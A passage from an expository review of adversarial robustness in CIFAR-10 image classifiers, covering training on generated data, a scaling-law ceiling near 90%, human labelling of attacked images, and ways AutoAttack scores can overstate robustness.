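Training lasted 1,000 epochs. If an epoch is 50,000 images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, the network in the first row was trained on each real photograph 1,000 times. With 90% generated images, the network was trained on each real photograph about 100 times and on each of the 50 million generated images about once. Leaving out the remaining real photographs lowers the score by only 0.2 points.

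Wu and colleagues did not use early stopping, and training the same network for 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000 raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 72.52%. So robust overfitting comes largely from having too few distinct images, at least on CIFAR-10. The table probably overstates the benefit of more data for other architectures, because the networks used here are vision transformers, which need more data than convolutional networks.

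### The scaling fit and its ceiling

If more images and larger networks keep helping, enough of both might solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training eight convolutional networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. They modelled the loss on attacked test images as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow, and E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images, measured by a distance called FID that is zero for a perfect generator.

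They fitted the main constants to 40 training runs with one generator, then fitted the quality terms to runs with three others. The formula accurately predicted the losses for two further generators not used in the fit. By this formula, the previous record network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters and the same budget scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, about one point more than the larger network.

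The formula implies that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Their record network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

The fitted formula describes the trained networks well, but the ceiling it predicts lies almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest of them. A second formula, which treats image quality differently, gives a remaining loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, so the ceiling does not depend on one equation. Both formulas assume that the smooth trend continues, and both describe a single architecture on a single data set. Wu and colleagues later reached 74.97% with a transformer, but this advance is too small to test the prediction. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues gained 11.4 points over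 the previous record by scaling up, so there is no sign of a plateau there yet.

### Attacked images that people misread

A ceiling below 100% could mean that networks cannot learn the task, or that some attacked images no longer match their labels. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their record network misclassified under AutoAttack. The network gets 632 images wrong even without an attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the three people then labelled the originals.

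An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 of the 2,629 images, or 28%, were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. The rest showed no clear object of the labelled class.

On average, the people gave the original label to 64% of the attacked images. Assuming they would also have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues take this as support for the ceiling.

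The scaling formula's prediction and the human figure are less comparable than their match suggests, because they involve different attacks. The formula predicts how a future network would do against attacks aimed at that network, while the human figure comes from attacks aimed at one existing network, not at people. The images were also hard to classify before they were attacked. Average human accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, which implies that people misclassified 11% to 15% of the originals, depending on whether the 25% is a difference in percentage points or a proportion. Perhaps a third of the human mistakes on the attacked versions would therefore have happened without an attack.

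Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three raters from one team are also a very small sample. They put some of the images online as a quiz so that others could add to the estimate, but nobody appears to have published a larger repeat of the test.

Even so, the invalid images make the standard score understate the protection against consistent attacks. An attack that hides the horse from people too is inconsistent, yet it lowers the score. The understatement may grow as networks improve, since Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

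If the human judgements are right and no label-preserving attack exists on any of the 727 invalid images, the network withstands label-preserving attacks on 7,371 + 727 = 8,098 images, or 81%. The other 1,902 remain errors because each has an altered version that people still label correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues instead drop the invalid images from the test, which gives 79.49%. Both figures may be too high, because AutoAttack stops once it finds a successful perturbation for an image. If that perturbation is invalid, a label-preserving one may still exist.

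The score for strictly consistent attacks could be higher than 81%, because an attacked image of a horse may look less like a horse than the original did, even if people still recognise it. But the score cannot exceed the clean accuracy of 93.68%.

Invalid images may also affect training. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the attacks used in training can produce such images. The network then learns to answer "horse" for a picture that no longer shows a horse. Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of insensitivity in networks trained on handwritten digits.

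Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, are more pessimistic about how closely robust networks match human vision. They adjusted random noise until a network was more than 90% confident that the image showed, say, a cat. They repeated this many times and measured how many dimensions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack produced sets of images with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust networks' sets had far more dimensions than the photographs.

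Part of that correlation probably comes from the method. A tiny change to noise is enough to make a fragile network classify it as a cat, so the final images vary in almost as many directions as the noise did. Robust networks require larger changes, which leave less of the noise. The experiment is still good evidence that robust networks confidently detect objects in images where people see none. It doesn't contradict the human test, because its images were far from any photograph and Salvatore and colleagues did not ask people to label attacked photographs.

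### What the scores cannot establish

AutoAttack can miss successful perturbations, and the leaderboard has several examples. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds an operator that removes small variations in a trained network's internal features. It appeared to raise the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' record network under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%.

Gradient attacks work poorly on such an operator because its gradient is zero in the flat parts. When attackers used a smooth approximation of the operator to compute the gradient, accuracy fell to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. The same substitution lowered another MeanSparse network's accuracy from 72.08% to 68.94%. The best ImageNet entry in Bunzel's list also uses MeanSparse, and he reports the plain AutoAttack score, so its 62.12% may be too high as well.

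In another case, attackers applied perturbations computed for one network to a second network built from it, and the second network's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. AutoAttack had missed these perturbations even though they lay within the allowed radius.

A certificate avoids this problem, but at a large loss of accuracy. One certified CIFAR-10 network from 2020 has an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack and a provable accuracy of 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy on the test set is known to within 0.4 points. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Its accuracy under consistent attacks must therefore lie between 32.24% and 44.73%. The record network has no such certificate, so 73.71% is not a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy under consistent attacks.

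No image benchmark reports the consistent robust error, because nobody knows the true score of a photograph. One could approximate the score by asking many people to label each picture and recording the share who choose each class. A consistent attack would then have to leave those shares roughly unchanged. The attacker would have to search among the perturbations that meet this condition, so checking finished attacks would not be enough. Each step of the search would need new human labels or a model that predicts them reliably, even on adversarial examples.
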